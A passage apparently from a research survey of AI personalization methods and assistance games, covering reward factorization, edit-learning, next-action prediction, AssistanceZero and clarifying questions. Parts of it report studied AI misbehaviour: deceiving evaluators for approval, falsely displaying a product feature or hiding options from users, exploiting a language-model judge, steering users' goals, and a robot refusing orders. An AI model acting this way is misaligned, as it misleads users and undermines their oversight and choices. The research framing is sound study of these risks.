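average of log P(choice | z) − KL(q(z | the user's choices) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's other choices. The second keeps q close to a fixed starting distribution p(z), so a few answers don't make the system overconfident. A new user answers a few questions (Poddar and colleagues envisage two to eight), and the system needs no further training.

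Poddar and colleagues tested this method on two types of simulated user, one that chose the more helpful response and one that chose the more honest response. It correctly predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a single reward model. With four types of user, it predicted 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for the single model. The test excluded pairs of responses on which all users agreed, so a single model could hardly do better than chance with two types. The advantage would be smaller on ordinary data, where people agree about many answers.

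### Weighted sums of shared rewards

Two groups simplified this in 2025 by assuming that people differ only in how much weight they give to the same few qualities. The reward for user u is then

r_u(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Jφ_J(x, y)

Each φ is a base reward that all users share, and each user has their own weights w. The system learns the base rewards from many people's choices. For a new user, it keeps these fixed and estimates only the weights.

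Suppose there are two base rewards, one for brevity and one for explanation. Bare code scores 2 for brevity and 0 for explanation, while explained code scores 0 and 2. A new developer compares four such pairs and picks the explained version three times. If the weights on the two rewards add up to 1, the best fit is 0.225 for brevity and 0.775 for explanation. With these weights, explained code scores 1.1 higher than bare code, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 75% chance that the developer picks it.

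The system can now predict choices between kinds of answers the developer has never compared. A long tutorial that scores −2 and 3 has a reward of 1.88, and a brief explanation that scores 1 and 1 has a reward of 1.00, so this developer should prefer the tutorial 71% of the time. Somebody who weighs the two qualities equally should prefer it 38% of the time.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learned the qualities from users' choices without naming them in advance. This is difficult because training can drift between equivalent solutions. For example, doubling every base reward and halving every weight leaves all predictions unchanged. To stabilise training, they penalised large weights and started from a singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a big table by a few patterns.

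They also chose each question to reduce the uncertainty about the new user's weights, using a formula of the same form as DEPO's exploration bonus. Fifteen such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The system can then answer by writing several candidates and returning the one with the highest personal reward, which leaves the language model unchanged.

In the most direct test, 28 volunteers each made 15 choices and then compared personalized answers with GPT-4o's standard ones. They preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is a good result for so few choices, especially since the base rewards came from simulated users.

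*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) needed even fewer answers. It used PRISM, a collection of real conversations in which people from 75 countries judged responses. With about four examples on average from each of 643 new users, the method predicted 71% of choices, compared with 61% for one shared reward model and 58% for variational preference learning.

The gain was smaller on Reddit summaries, where 20 new users gave 50 examples each. It was 6.2 points when the base rewards came from 100 examples per training user, but 2.4 points with 150, because the shared model improved more with the extra data.

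### What the 2026 tests found

Newer methods mostly keep the weighted sum and change how they estimate the weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) objects to treating the estimated weights as exact. The objection is fair, since someone with no preference would still have a 31% chance of picking the explained code in at least three of four comparisons. Meta reward modeling, from *One Adapts to Any* (2026), trains the shared rewards to adapt to a new user from a few examples.

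Progress since 2024 is hard to establish. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), which proposes further training at the time of use, tested three competing methods from 2026 on small reward models. With two types of user, meta reward modeling scored 69.6% and the other two methods scored within three points of chance. With four types, meta reward modeling scored 59.4%. Poddar and colleagues reported higher scores in 2024 on tests of the same name, but with different models.

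On PersonalLLM, a set of simulated users, meta reward modeling scored 58%, whereas Bose and colleagues had reported more than 93%. Part of the difference is probably due to the questions, since Bose and colleagues asked which of each user's highest- and lowest-scoring answers was better. Their simulated users' scores were also weighted sums of ten reward models, which is the form their method assumes.

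Even the methods' relative performance changes between tests. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), variational preference learning was the strongest of the older personal reward models. A new ranking model matched it using people's past interactions, without asking them to compare anything.

General-purpose models don't solve the problem either. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), no model reached 76% in any domain, not even Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the frontier models. Larger models weren't reliably better, as a 7-billion-parameter reward model beat a 20-billion-parameter one from the same family in all three domains. These tests cover only reward models. Whether a chatbot's memory feature follows a user's stated preference also depends on whether the software saves it and retrieves it at the right moment.

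### Reading preferences from edits

People who write with an assistant often correct its drafts. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, turned such corrections into written preferences with an algorithm called CIPHER:

1. When a request arrives, the system finds the most similar past requests and the preferences it stored with them.
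2. A language model merges these into one description, such as "bullet points, brief".
3. The assistant writes a draft with this description in its prompt.
4. If the user changes the draft substantially, the language model compares the two versions and writes down a preference that would explain the edits.
5. The system stores this preference with the request.

GPT-4 simulated a user with different preferences for each kind of document. Over 200 requests, CIPHER reduced editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. A version that learned a single preference for all documents needed more editing on summaries than a version that learned nothing. One person's preferences can therefore differ between tasks much as two people's preferences do, and a single set of weights per user would not capture this.

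People took part only in small checks. Three people left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unedited, compared with 77% when the assistant knew the true preference. Gao and colleagues describe the extra processing as small, but for summaries CIPHER's best version processed twice as many tokens as an assistant that didn't learn.

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), a model lists the preferences behind each user edit and adds them to the next prompt. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) instead trains the model on edits in deployment logs, from one user or from many. Training on many users' edits brings back the problem of pooling different users' preferences.

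### A few hundred bytes per user

Written preferences take up space in every prompt. Jev-DLC, an October 2026 method, stores at most 324 bytes per user, or about a third of a gigabyte for a million users. It works only when the assistant picks from a fixed list of actions and the user either accepts the choice or names a replacement.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-DLC*, leave the language model frozen and adjust its scores in two ways. One adjustment counts how often the user has ended up with each action. The other is a correction vector μ, which changes after a mistake:

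μ ← μ + τd, where τ = min(1, ℓ / ‖d‖²)

Here d is the difference between the model's internal representations of the right action and the wrong one, and ℓ is how far the right action falls short of a lead of 1. If the right action trails by 0.2 and ‖d‖² is 1.5, then ℓ is 1.2 and τ is 0.8. The correction adds 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to the right action's lead, which brings it to 1. If the lead is already at least 1, nothing changes. The correction also partly carries over to similar pairs of actions in later requests.

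The main test was to predict which of 15 tags a person would give a film. Jev-DLC was right 44.8% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the frozen model and 42.4% for a version that reread the user's last four decisions. After at least two pieces of feedback, Jev-DLC reached 56.1%.

Most of this gain may come from simple counting. A rule that only counted past choices, giving less weight to older ones, scored 43.9%. Its score differs from Jev-DLC's by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval of −1.3 to 3.4, so the true difference could be zero. On news recommendations, where the items keep changing, another method did better overall.

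### Predicting what a person will do next

LongNAP requires no feedback, but it does require access to the user's screen. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to turn 1.9 million phone screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. The screenshots came from 20 people over four weeks in 2021.

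LongNAP reads the user's last 16 actions and writes a short note about what may be going on. It uses the note to search its memory of earlier notes, then revises its reasoning and predicts the next eight actions. For instance, if someone has just received reviews of a research paper, the memory may show that this person usually messages co-authors on Slack. During training, once the person has acted, a language model scores the prediction from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what they did, and LongNAP saves the best reasoning to its memory.

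LongNAP, trained separately for each person on two weeks of their data, scored 0.38 on average. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.27 when given examples from the same person's history. The model that scored the predictions also supplied the training reward, so LongNAP could have learned that model's quirks, but two of the researchers also preferred LongNAP's predictions when they compared them themselves. LongNAP's lead over Gemini fell from 39% to 13% for people whose data wasn't used in training.

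Only 17% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, the level at which most of the predicted actions match. The share was 26% among its most confident predictions. Under Cursor Tab's simple reward, a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The two measures differ, but comparing them suggests that LongNAP should stay silent most of the time. *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a benchmark for predicting a user's next edit request, also warns that frequent wrong suggestions could make an assistant worse to use.

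### What each method costs and what the user can see

| Method | Needed from a new user | Stored per user | Extra computation | Can the user read and correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning | 2 to 8 choices | A hidden vector | One pass through an encoder | No |
| Weighted base rewards | About 4 to 20 choices | A few weights | A small regression, then several candidate answers per request | Partly, if the base rewards have clear names |
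| CIPHER | Ordinary edits | Written preferences | Up to three more model calls per request | Yes |
| Jev-DLC | Accepted or replaced actions | Up to 324 bytes | Under a millisecond | The counts only, though a reset is easy |
| LongNAP | Two weeks of screen activity | Model weights and written notes | A training run | The notes, but not the weights |

Weighted base rewards and Jev-DLC are the easiest methods to scale to millions of users. LongNAP is the hardest, and Shaikh and colleagues say that keeping separate weights for every user is a practical obstacle.

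Written preferences, like the personas in RLHI, best suit the human half of bidirectional alignment because a developer can delete a line that is wrong, but they may be less accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues compared their method with instructions that PRISM participants had written themselves. Answers based on these instructions beat standard answers 61.9% of the time, according to a model judge, compared with 76.7% for answers from their method, using only five choices. People may find it easier to recognise what they like than to describe it.

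A middle way is to label the base rewards and let users adjust the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate labels for theirs, such as "Informal vs. Formal". Such labels are guesses about what a base reward measures, so changing a weight may have effects the user didn't expect.

None of the lightweight methods handles a change of mind especially well. Fitting weights to all of a user's answers gives last year's choices the same weight as yesterday's. Jev-DLC's counts never decay, although its correction vectors can reverse. CIPHER searches by similarity, not date, so it can retrieve a preference from the developer's wary phase long after that phase has ended.

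### Does personalization narrow what people see?

Shaikh and colleagues compare the risk with filter bubbles on social media, where a feed shows people mostly what they already like. This could happen to the developer who chose explained code three times out of four. With β at 0.1 and a starting policy that writes both versions equally often, the best policy for this developer would give bare code about once in 59,000 answers. Always returning the highest-scoring candidate has much the same effect. If the developer's taste then changed, the assistant would have little chance to detect the change, because it would hardly ever offer bare code.

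A shared model can also narrow what people get, by giving nearly everybody the style that the majority prefers. Personal models at least preserve the variety between people, though they can still narrow what each person gets. Much of that narrowing comes from how strongly the system optimizes the reward rather than from what it knows about the user. With β at 1, the same developer would still get bare code a quarter of the time. A system could also keep asking about alternatives when its estimate of the weights is uncertain or old.

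These replies work less well for another case Shaikh and colleagues raise, that of a person who habitually procrastinates. LongNAP would predict the procrastination correctly, and an assistant that acted on the prediction would help the person procrastinate. More variety wouldn't fix this, because even a complete record of what someone does doesn't separate what they want to do from what they tend to do. Shaikh and colleagues suggest asking people about their values and using the answers to steer the model, as other researchers have tried with social media feeds, but they haven't tested this with LongNAP.

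## Assistance games: acting for a user whose goal is unknown

When a developer opens a failing test, LongNAP would try to predict what the developer does next. An assistant could be more useful if it inferred the developer's goal and did part of the work. Assistance games formally model this situation. The person's goal is hidden from the assistant, and everything the person does is evidence about it.

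An assistance game consists of:

- a set of states s, such as all possible versions of a codebase
- one set of actions for the person and another for the assistant
- a rule for how these actions change the state
- a reward R(s, h, a; θ) that both players share, where h is the person's action, a is the assistant's and θ is the goal
- starting probabilities for θ, which only the person can observe

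Both players try to maximise

the average of Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ)

where γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. This is close to the trajectory objective of Chen and colleagues, but here the assistant has to earn the reward without knowing θ.

One of the idea's two main origins is *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), which studied people who pick a goal from a finite list, such as a folder they want to reach on a computer. The assistant watches them navigate and offers shortcuts. It substantially reduced people's effort in two simple games, and in folder navigation it compared well with a system that other researchers had hand-designed for the task.

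Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment, with fixed habits. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a second player, who can choose actions to teach the robot. In the paper's example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, this person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, but a robot that saw this might make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, their own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.04 less, but the robot can infer a nearly even preference and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more.

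### Turning the game into a planning problem

A two-player game is hard to solve because each player's best action depends on how the other behaves. Researchers usually simplify it by fixing a model of the person that gives the probability of each human action in each state for each possible goal. The person then becomes part of the assistant's environment again, and only the goal θ is hidden. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the assistant can't observe part of the state.

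The assistant's belief, its current probabilities over what the user might want, changes with every action it sees:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(action | state, θ)

Suppose the developer wants either to fix a bug or to add a feature, and the assistant starts by giving each goal a 50% probability. The developer then opens a failing test, which has a 40% chance of happening if the goal is to fix the bug and a 10% chance if it is to add the feature. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance gives 0.20 and 0.05, so the assistant now gives the bug fix an 80% probability and the feature 20%.

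If helping with the right goal earns 1 and helping with the wrong one earns −1, starting on the bug now has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Before the developer opened the test, the expected value was 0. A second action with the same four-to-one ratio would raise the belief to 94% and the expected value to 0.88. Waiting for that action has a drawback, though, because the developer is doing the work in the meantime.

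Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal assistant needs only the current state and its belief about the user's goal, not the whole history. Even so, Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete, so exact solutions are impractical for large problems. They also found an easier special case, in which help never does harm and competent people accept it whenever it is useful. In that case, a simple short-sighted rule loses little compared with an assistant that knows the goal, and doubling the number of possible goals adds only a fixed amount to the loss.

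### A building assistant with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

For years, experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the block-building video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the plan. They build on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, with ten block types, including air. Correctly placing or removing a block earns a reward of 1, and doing so incorrectly earns −1.

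Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The PPO assistant learned to build almost nothing. As with Cursor Tab's suggestions, acting raises the expected reward only if the chance of being right is above a threshold, here 50%. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, so early training mainly teaches it to leave the blocks alone.

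The lesson is hard to unlearn because the reward is very noisy. It also includes the results of the person's actions, and even a sensible guess about the plan is sometimes wrong. PPO has to learn from this one signal both to predict the plan and to act on its predictions at the same time.

Rewarding PPO only for the blocks it placed helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

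### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, the system that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero knows the rules of its games. A building assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are correct, so it has to predict both. Its neural network has four outputs, called heads:

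- The policy head suggests promising actions.
- The value head estimates the total future reward.
- The goal head gives the probability of each block type at each position.
- The human-action head predicts the person's next action.

Each simulated sequence then works as follows:

1. The search picks an assistant action that has done well so far, or one that the policy head favours and the search has rarely tried.
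2. It draws a human action from the human-action head's probabilities.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions. If a stone block has an 80% chance of being correct, placing it counts as 0.6.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a new situation, where the value head estimates the rest. This estimate updates the scores of the actions that led there.

During training, the assistant runs 100 such simulations before each action and favours the actions that the search tried most often. The network learns from the resulting games by minimising a weighted sum of five terms:

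L = λ₁ KL(search policy ‖ policy head) + λ₂ (value head − actual future reward)² − λ₃ log P(true goal) + λ₄ KL(new goal prediction ‖ earlier goal prediction) − λ₅ log P(actual human action)

The first term trains the policy head to imitate the search, so that finding good actions takes less searching next time. The second, third and fifth make the other heads' predictions more accurate. The fourth keeps the goal head from overfitting to the most recent houses. Removing this term lowered the assistant's share of the building from 25.2% to 18.1% in a small test. Removing the assistant's memory of earlier steps lowered its share to about zero, as one would expect if it has to build up a belief over time.

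Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on unseen houses with a simulated person who imitated human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | None |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

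As the last row shows, the policy head performs just as well without search once training is over, so serving another user takes only one pass through the network per action. The network also doesn't need separate weights for each user, because it learns about the current user through the memory it keeps during the session.

### Which simulated person trains the best assistant?

All this depends on the model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models. Two, trained with PPO and AlphaZero, simply learned to build well. Three imitated recordings of five people building 18 houses in total, nine alone and nine with a human assistant. The other three used piKL, which searches for high-reward actions but stays close to what the imitation model would do.

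Prediction error in the table is the average negative log of the probability the model assigned to real players' actions when they built alone, so lower is better.

| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo recordings | 2.11 | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted recordings | 2.13 | 40% | 71% |
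| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo recordings | 2.18 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted recordings | 2.25 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The two reward-driven models built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The imitation models predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated over a session. The piKL models came close to people on both measures.

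Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the reward-driven ones produced the worst. Assuming that people are nearly perfect planners therefore makes assistants worse in practice, and a few hours of recordings can be enough to avoid much of this problem, at least in a game with a visible plan.

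### Results with real players

The final assistant trained with the piKL model based on all recordings. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. One predicted the person's next action from 10,000 simulated games and took that action when it was confident, much as code autocomplete does. The other started from this model and learned to imitate a human expert assistant. With the piKL model playing the person, the results were:

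| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | None |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen participants then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero broke the others.

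This is good evidence that planning under uncertainty can produce a useful assistant, but weaker evidence that it beats current training methods. Laidlaw and colleagues did not run a full RLHF baseline. They argue that annotators would struggle to judge single actions in Minecraft, since more than half are just movements. They also argue that imitation alone often comes close to RLHF in language models. However, their imitation-trained assistant learned its expert behaviour from only nine games, while AssistanceZero trained for about 8 million simulated steps with access to the correct reward.

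The players also had a complete, unchanging plan in front of them, unlike the developer who trusts suggestions one week and checks them carefully the next.

### Does a shared goal remove the reason to deceive?

RLHF rewards responses that an evaluator likes, so if hiding an error message makes the evaluator happier, training favours hiding it. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove this incentive because the reward depends on the person's actual goal and on what happens. The person's approval is only evidence about the goal, so the assistant gains nothing by deceiving the person into approving.

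*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the argument works. An assistant installs software on a remote machine, with a 50% chance of success, and can switch on a log that shows the result. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without the log, running the experiment earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so the person does nothing and earns 0. With the log, the person runs it only after a success and earns an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore switches on the log, even though this reveals its own failures.

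They also prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to hide anything to reach the best result. But they find three situations in which even an assistant that fully shares the person's goal has a reason to interfere with what the person sees.

The person is choosing from ten software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. If the assistant can't speak, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. If it can explain which versions are compatible, it doesn't need to remove any, as long as the explanation takes no time or effort and the person understands it.

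**Curiosity about preferences.** Suppose a person is choosing between two similar computers, but it matters more for the assistant to learn whether they prefer graphics processors to ordinary ones. The assistant can falsely show one of the computers as having a graphics processor and see which one the person picks. It no longer has this reason to deceive the person if they can tell it what they want.

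**Human error.** An assistant can help a person who makes mistakes by hiding details from them. Suppose it can show either a long manual page, which gives the exact benefit of each of two command options, or a short summary, which shows only which option is better. The better option is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. The person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so they make more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the manual, the average result is half of 1 × 73.1% plus half of 7 × 99.9%, or 3.86. With the summary, the person expects the better option to be worth 4, and the average result is slightly higher, at 4 × 98.2%, or 3.93.

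The reasoning behind this seemingly harmless summary can also lead an assistant to hide much more. In a simulation with five products, Emmons and colleagues found that when the person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid as many products as it could. In effect, it made the choice itself, even though it knew less about the products than the person did.

So the argument holds for deception aimed at approval, but it doesn't rule out withholding information for the person's supposed benefit. Such withholding would conflict with the human half of bidirectional alignment. Emmons and colleagues suggest showing users when an assistant interferes and letting them override it.

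### When the model of the person is wrong

The anti-deception argument depends on the assistant interpreting people correctly. The assistant can misinterpret them if its list of possible goals omits the true one. Suppose the developer starts deleting tests because the whole module is obsolete, but the assistant still considers only the bug and the feature. If deleting tests has a 0.4% chance under the first goal and a 0.1% chance under the second, the assistant's belief moves to 80% and 20%, as before. Because the update compares only the listed goals, the assistant can become confident in one of them even when none explains the action.

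*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that a robot with an incomplete list of goals may refuse even a person's first order if no goal on the list makes that order the best choice. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) offers a partial remedy: if a person's correction is unlikely under every goal, the robot lowers its confidence in all of them. In the example, the 0.4% would be the warning sign.

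The assistant can also have the right list of possible goals but a wrong model of how people pursue them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tested assistants with simulated people who were still learning which options were good. Assistants that ignored this learning were worse than no assistance in almost every case. This is particularly relevant to developers still working out how far to trust an AI system.

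People may also act to teach, like the person who made one paperclip and one staple. The same action can then mean something different, so its meaning depends on the person's whole strategy. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) builds this dependence into its method. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that if the assistant doesn't know whether someone is teaching, it is safer to interpret their actions literally.

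A wrong model also makes withholding information more dangerous. An assistant that underestimates someone's judgement has the same reason to hide options as one helping a person who really chooses at random. The person then sees fewer options and has less chance to show that the assistant is mistaken.

### A recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a chatbot in an assistance game:

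1. Treat messages as actions and the conversation so far as the state.
2. Collect many written descriptions of tasks to serve as goals.
3. Prompt a language model to play a user with one of these tasks, possibly after training it on real conversations.
4. Have another language model read the task description after the conversation and judge whether the assistant completed the task.
5. Train the assistant, which never sees the description, to earn a high score over the whole conversation.

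Such an assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because a good early question can raise the final score. It would also gain nothing from fooling the simulated user, since the judge decides the reward.

But the assistant could still gain by fooling the judge. The Minecraft experiment couldn't test this problem because a program counted the correct blocks exactly. When the judge is a language model, training can exploit its mistakes just as it can exploit a reward model's. Knowing the task helps the judge, but the judge may still miss a hidden bug. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a strong model often failed to prefer the corrected version of an answer when it couldn't see the user's complaint.

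For coding, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a better check, which defines the goal as a set of tests that the simulated user can't fully see. The assistant then has a reason to fix bugs even if the user wouldn't notice them. This protects users only against faults that the tests cover, and many requests, such as making code easier to read, have no obvious test.

Laidlaw and colleagues left training a language model with this recipe to future work. Later papers have carried out parts of it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a conversational assistance game with goals in ordinary language, and tests its assistant with a simulated user that differs from the assistant's own model of the user. OpenClaw-RL also trained on simulated users, but it learned from scores and hints without keeping a belief over goals. No one has yet tested the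 full recipe, ending with real users, as was done in Minecraft.

### Letting the list of goals change

A fixed θ describes most conversations poorly. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) replace θ with a set of written goals that can grow, shrink and change, and call the result an open-universe assistance game. Someone who asks for cake ingredients may later specify a vanilla cake for 12 people and then rule out dairy. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

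Nobody can list every possible goal in advance, so exact planning is impossible. Ma and colleagues' method, GOOD, uses a language model to approximate it. After each exchange, the model proposes new sets of goals, removes implausible ones and ranks the rest.

One version ranks the sets by comparing two at a time. The more likely set gets two win points and the other gets two loss points. If both seem equally likely, each gets one win point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one loss point. A set with five win points and two loss points has an estimated probability of 5/7, or 71%. The assistant acts on sets with a high and stable estimate, and may ask about the others.

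In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, ranking worked well when the right goal was among the candidates, but a language model didn't reliably put it there. When the correct answer was one of 20 candidates, the pairwise method always found it, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate or for probabilities worked 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, the pairwise method's score fell to 33%, compared with 37% for a model that simply answered the question.

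Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, using simulated users and language-model judges. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that used only the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. This standard is lenient because a different version could meet it in each domain. GOOD also scored far higher on interpretability, but any system that didn't display its goals lost points.

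The readable list is still an advantage, because a developer could see "explain every change" on it and delete the line once it no longer applies. Ma and colleagues haven't yet tested such corrections with people.

Letting goals change can also create an incentive for manipulation. If θ is fixed, an assistant gains nothing by trying to change what the person wants. But if the reward counts satisfied goals and the conversation can alter those goals, an assistant trained on it could gain by steering people towards goals that are easy to satisfy. GOOD doesn't train on this reward, so the problem applies more to the framework than to the current method.

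### Helping without guessing the goal

Another approach is to leave the important decisions to the person. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program and stop where the developer has a real choice. Their method, Empower, is named after empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions influence what happens later. Typing boilerplate has little influence because it is predictable.

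Training needs only existing programs. Empower cuts each program at a random point and asks a language model how probable the following text was. It then trains the assistant on the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η

When η is 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 98%, 97%, 95% and 50%, the first three have a joint probability of 90%, and all four have 45%. The assistant therefore learns to write three tokens and stop.

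A Llama assistant trained this way more than doubled the share of programming problems that a simulated programmer solved, compared with the best alternative. The simulated programmer was the same Gemma model that had written the training programs, which probably made its next steps easier to predict. Empower also produced the most correct programs when a different model acted as the programmer.

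Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. The comparison was an untrained assistant whose suggestions stopped after 20 tokens.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Most participants (78%) said they would rather use Empower. By these averages, each participant accepted about 17 of its suggestions, compared with 21 from the other assistant, so the benefit again seems to come largely from fewer interruptions. Both acceptance rates are far below the 25% threshold of Cursor Tab's simple reward. The study also used a much looser η of 4, which allows continuations with probabilities as low as 6%. All the tasks were short programming problems, which have clearer goals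 than most software projects.

Empower is easy to scale because it needs no feedback and no separate model for each user. For the same reason, it doesn't learn from its users or follow their changing preferences. It still needs a model of people, and uses a language model to guess what they would write. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending it to agents that take predictable actions automatically, but such an agent could help people procrastinate, as could one built on LongNAP.

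Empower also never asks questions, because Ellis and colleagues wanted to avoid interrupting people. When the code could reasonably continue in several ways, the developer has to write the next line alone, even if a five-second answer would have let the assistant write the next fifty lines.

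## Deciding when to ask, and training with simulated users

Training on single responses undervalues clarifying questions because their benefit comes later in the conversation. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response supplies complete code that also converts the text to lower case and drops common words, neither of which the user requested. Another asks which method of splitting to use and how to handle errors. A language model that rated the helpfulness of each response preferred the code, even though it was wrong for this user.

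Models trained this way rarely ask for clarification. On ambiguous questions from the Abg-CoQA test, GPT-4o asked 15% of the time and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 16%. Composer made the opposite mistake and asked needless questions, so an assistant needs some rule for when a question is worth the interruption.

### Reducing uncertainty or improving the outcome

One rule is to ask the question that most reduces uncertainty about the user, and to stop once the assistant is confident enough. Another, which decision theorists developed in the 1960s, is to ask the question with the highest value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the result.

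Suppose the developer asks an assistant to tidy up a module. The assistant doesn't know whether the developer indents with tabs or spaces (50% each), or whether it may rename public functions (20% yes, 80% no). An answer about tabs would remove 1 bit of uncertainty and an answer about names 0.72 bits, so under the first rule the assistant asks about tabs. But the code editor reformats indentation automatically, so the answer wouldn't affect the result. If the assistant leaves the names alone without asking, it has an 80% chance of doing what the developer wants. An answer about names would raise this to 100%, so under the second rule that question is worth 0.2 of a successful task and the one about tabs is worth nothing.

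*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* shows that the first rule is a special case of the second. The two rules are the same if asking questions carries no penalty, acting reveals no new information, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability the assistant gives to the user's true intent. The assistant is then rewarded for knowing what the user wants, whether or not that knowledge improves its work.

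The only reason for an assistant not to ask a question is the burden of asking, such as the time it takes the user to answer. Getting an answer cannot lower the expected result, because the assistant can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway.

### REVOIR: comparing a question with an action

REVOIR, the September 2026 method from the same paper, applies the second rule to conversations. It needs no training and works as follows:

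1. A language model writes down several possible intents, five in the question-answering tests, and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as the belief.
2. The model drafts several questions and simulates how a user with each intent would answer them.
3. For each simulated answer, it updates the belief, drafts the action it would then take, and scores this action against the possible intents.
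4. The value of asking is the average of these scores, weighted by the belief, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the answer.
5. The value of acting is the expected score of acting now, minus the cost of reading the response. If the user can correct a wrong attempt, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of the correction and subtracts its cost.
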